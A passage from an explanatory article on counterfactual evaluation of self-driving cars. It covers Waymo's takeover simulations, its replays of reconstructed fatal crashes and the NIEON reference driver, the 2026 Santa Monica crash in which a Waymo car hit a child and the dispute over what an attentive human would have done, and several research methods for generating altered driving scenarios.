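Waymo contrasts its generative model with reconstruction methods, which build a 3D scene from the recording and break down visually when the new route strays too far from the old one. The generative model keeps the scene realistic there, which is clearly better for testing the driving software. But it has a drawback for questions about one past drive, because a generated street corner looks equally convincing whether the cameras recorded it or the model made it up from other streets. With reconstruction, the visual breakdown at least shows where the recording ran out.

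The announcement doesn't specify how much of the original drive the model receives when it simulates a new route. If engineers give it the recorded positions of everyone else, it meets part of Zhang and colleagues' requirement. That isn't enough for Waymo's example, because whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding depends on what the other driver would have done. The recording shows only what that driver did when the car yielded.

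### What would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over

Developers were asking counterfactual questions well before generative video. When a trained operator in a test car takes the wheel, the log doesn't show what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimated this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with operators around Phoenix in 2019.

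For each takeover, Waymo ran the same version of the driving software in simulation, starting from the car's recorded position and speed and using the recorded sensor data. It then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap doesn't prove that there would have been a collision. For example, the software may slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator may take over and drive on. The driver behind then doesn't have to brake, so their recorded path overlaps with the slower simulated car. In such cases, Waymo replaced the part of the other driver's path recorded after the takeover with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

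More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The cars had 20 real contacts, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and the simulations added 27. Two of the real crashes were worse when simulated without the operator, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated. This gives the published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected none of these contacts to cause severe injury.

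A simulated outcome can depend heavily on the inferred state of another driver. In one case, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane late at night. In simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). The simulated vehicle made no attempt to avoid the crash because Schwall and colleagues had concluded, from the way it was driving and the circumstances, that its driver was significantly impaired or exhausted. This inference was a form of abduction that relied on human judgement. If the simulation had assumed an alert driver, the collision might not have happened.

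The models produce a single reaction for each situation, but real drivers' reaction times vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a collision. The method also applies the reaction model only where the first replay shows an overlap, so the model can remove a predicted collision but hardly ever add one. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise says that correctly understanding how people would have reacted to the car is critical to deciding whether a simulated collision counts.

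### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced human drivers with Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. After exclusions such as heavy vehicles and faster roads, 72 crashes remained. The software avoided all the collisions when it replaced the person whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the person who had to respond.

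The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that doesn't run the red light doesn't have the crash, and such cases test little beyond obeying the rules. The responder figure is more informative, but to get it the researchers departed from a strict counterfactual. A car that kept to the speed limit would often have reached the junction later than the human did, after the other vehicle had gone, so they shifted the timing to make the two meet. They were therefore measuring how the software handles such a conflict, which is a harder and more useful test than asking whether that particular person would have died.

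A drunk or distracted driver is easy to outperform, so Waymo also built a model of a good driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo (2022) described it as a driver who never gets distracted or tired. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The model estimates a response time from how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It then brakes, with deceleration rising by 30 m/s² every second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², and it can also swerve.

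In the 16 simulated conflicts that called for emergency action, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON cut it by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 conflicts is small, though the software also had the lower injury risk in every case.

NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, and until then it has the same speed and position as Waymo's software. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate emergency reactions, and they note that it doesn't measure how well a driver stays out of conflicts.

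### The human comparison in Santa Monica

That design matters for the crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

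Waymo didn't publish the calculation, but the braking figures for NIEON allow a rough reconstruction. If the car and the human both brake as NIEON does, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 2.1 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 4.1. With the child in the same place, the car must have begun to brake about 2 metres earlier, a distance it covers in a quarter of a second at 17 mph. Waymo's comparison therefore depends on the car reacting about a quarter of a second sooner than the human, which is plausible because computers react faster than people.

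The critics don't dispute the reaction time, but Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such models start when the child becomes visible and leave out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, points out that a child stepping out between double-parked cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off.

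If the attentive human had approached at 10 mph, with the child appearing at the same distance and the same response time, the car would have covered less ground before the driver reacted, and the brakes would have come on more than 2.1 metres from the child. By the same braking figures, stopping from 10 mph takes 1.8 metres, so the car would not have reached her.

Waymo's figure and Koopman's objection can therefore both be right, because Waymo replaces the driver's reaction but keeps the speed, while Koopman replaces the approach. The three-step recipe gives an answer for either replacement, but it can't determine which one is the fair standard for a driver near a school.

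The official facts partly support each side. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, confirms that the car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A human driving at the limit could have hit the child much harder. The report also places the crash only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond a 15 mph school zone. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. The nine-year-old child got out of the fifth car in a queue and crossed in front of it. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, and plans to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off times.

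Waymo's overall crash record can't settle a question about one crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

### Altered replays as explanations and tests

Passengers may ask why a car did something even when nothing went wrong. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that answers such questions by simulation. Suppose the ego car changed lanes after another car cut in and slowed down. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many possible continuations, in some of which the ego car changes lanes. A simple classifier then finds which features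 of the other cars' behaviour are associated with the lane change, and CEMA puts the strongest into a sentence, in this case that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. It finds the ego car's purpose, here a shorter journey, by comparing the rewards in the continuations with and without the lane change.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on IGP2, the planner that infers other drivers' goals. The causes it identified agreed with experts' explanations, and people rated its explanations at least as highly as ones written by humans. But CEMA samples continuations from the situation at the earlier moment, without conditioning on what the other car did next. Its result therefore describes what tends to make the planner change lanes from that situation, not whether it would have changed lanes in this drive if the other car hadn't slowed. Investigators can't rerun a human driver's decision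 to answer that narrower question, but the planner is a program, so developers with a log of its inputs, including any random numbers it drew, can change one input, rerun it and get the exact answer.

Other methods are called "counterfactual" even though they involve no past outcome. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) trained a network to merge onto a motorway, but it still collided in 48% of training-phase episodes. They added a check that runs before the network acts. It replaces the behaviour of one nearby car at a time with constant braking, constant speed or constant acceleration, and simulates each version for one second. If the network collides in too many of these simulations, a conventional lane-following program drives instead. The check reduced collisions and worked best with a strict limit on simulated collisions.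 Because it simulates only possible futures, it belongs with the planners that compare interventions.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start with a recorded scene that ended safely and look for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe. When paths cross, they score each candidate by dividing its speed relative to the ego car by the gap between their arrival times plus half a second. A car with a relative speed of 12 metres per second scores 6 if the gap is 1.5 seconds and 2 if it is 5.5 seconds. The system then changes the path of the highest-scoring road user to shrink the gap, and a learned traffic model simulates how everyone else responds.

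In simulations of 8 to 10 seconds, 22.7% of CounterScene's scenes ended in a collision with the altered car, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, the most realistic earlier method, and 15.3% for the most collision-prone earlier method. Each method could generate 16 versions of a scene and keep the most dangerous, so these rates don't estimate how often the scenes would really have ended in a collision. CounterScene generates its futures from three seconds of history. It is a good way to find hard tests for a planner, but it doesn't reconstruct what the yielding driver would have done in the original drive.

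### When the recorded outcome matters

At the side street, the planner has no recorded outcome for the red car yet, so the direct prediction is the right thing to compute. As the drive goes on, a good planner uses each new observation to infer hidden states. Isele's planner, for example, raises its estimate that a driver will yield when the driver starts to make room. This is the same kind of inference as abduction, but the planner applies it to its next action, not to the action it has already rejected.

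The outcome of a drive can mislead someone judging the car's choice. In Cruise's left-turn crash of June 2022, the car braked for an oncoming vehicle that then went straight instead of turning right. Suppose that, on the information available, there was an 80% chance of the right turn, and that driving on would have led to a crash if the vehicle turned, while braking would have led to one if it didn't. Braking then carried a 20% risk of a crash, and driving on an 80% risk. Driving on would have been better in that episode, but braking was still the correct choice given the forecast. If the car made a mistake, it was in giving the turn an 80% chance when the vehicle was moving at that speed.

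Learning from crashes runs into the same problem. Out of 100 such turns, braking would cause 20 crashes and prevent 80. Engineers who replayed only those 20 crashes would find that driving on was better every time, and might remove the feature that prevented the other 80. Waymo reduces this risk by analysing every takeover, whether or not it came close to a crash. Learning in general doesn't need counterfactuals, since SAFER improved by fitting its model to thousands of simulated collisions. But an engineer who wants to know whether a software change would have prevented one particular crash has to reproduce that crash, including its outcome, and then change the software.

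Assigning blame requires the most information. In a hypothetical trial at left turns, 30% of oncoming drivers brake hard when the ego car turns, and 30% also brake hard when it waits. The same drivers might brake in both cases, for reasons unrelated to the ego car, or one group might brake only when the car turns and a different group only when it waits. Both explanations fit the trial results exactly. If a driver braked hard as the ego car turned, waiting would have changed nothing under the first explanation but would have prevented the braking under the second.

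Further trials of this kind can't separate the two accounts, but evidence from the episode itself might. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video from Santa Monica, including footage of what the child was doing before she came out from behind the car.
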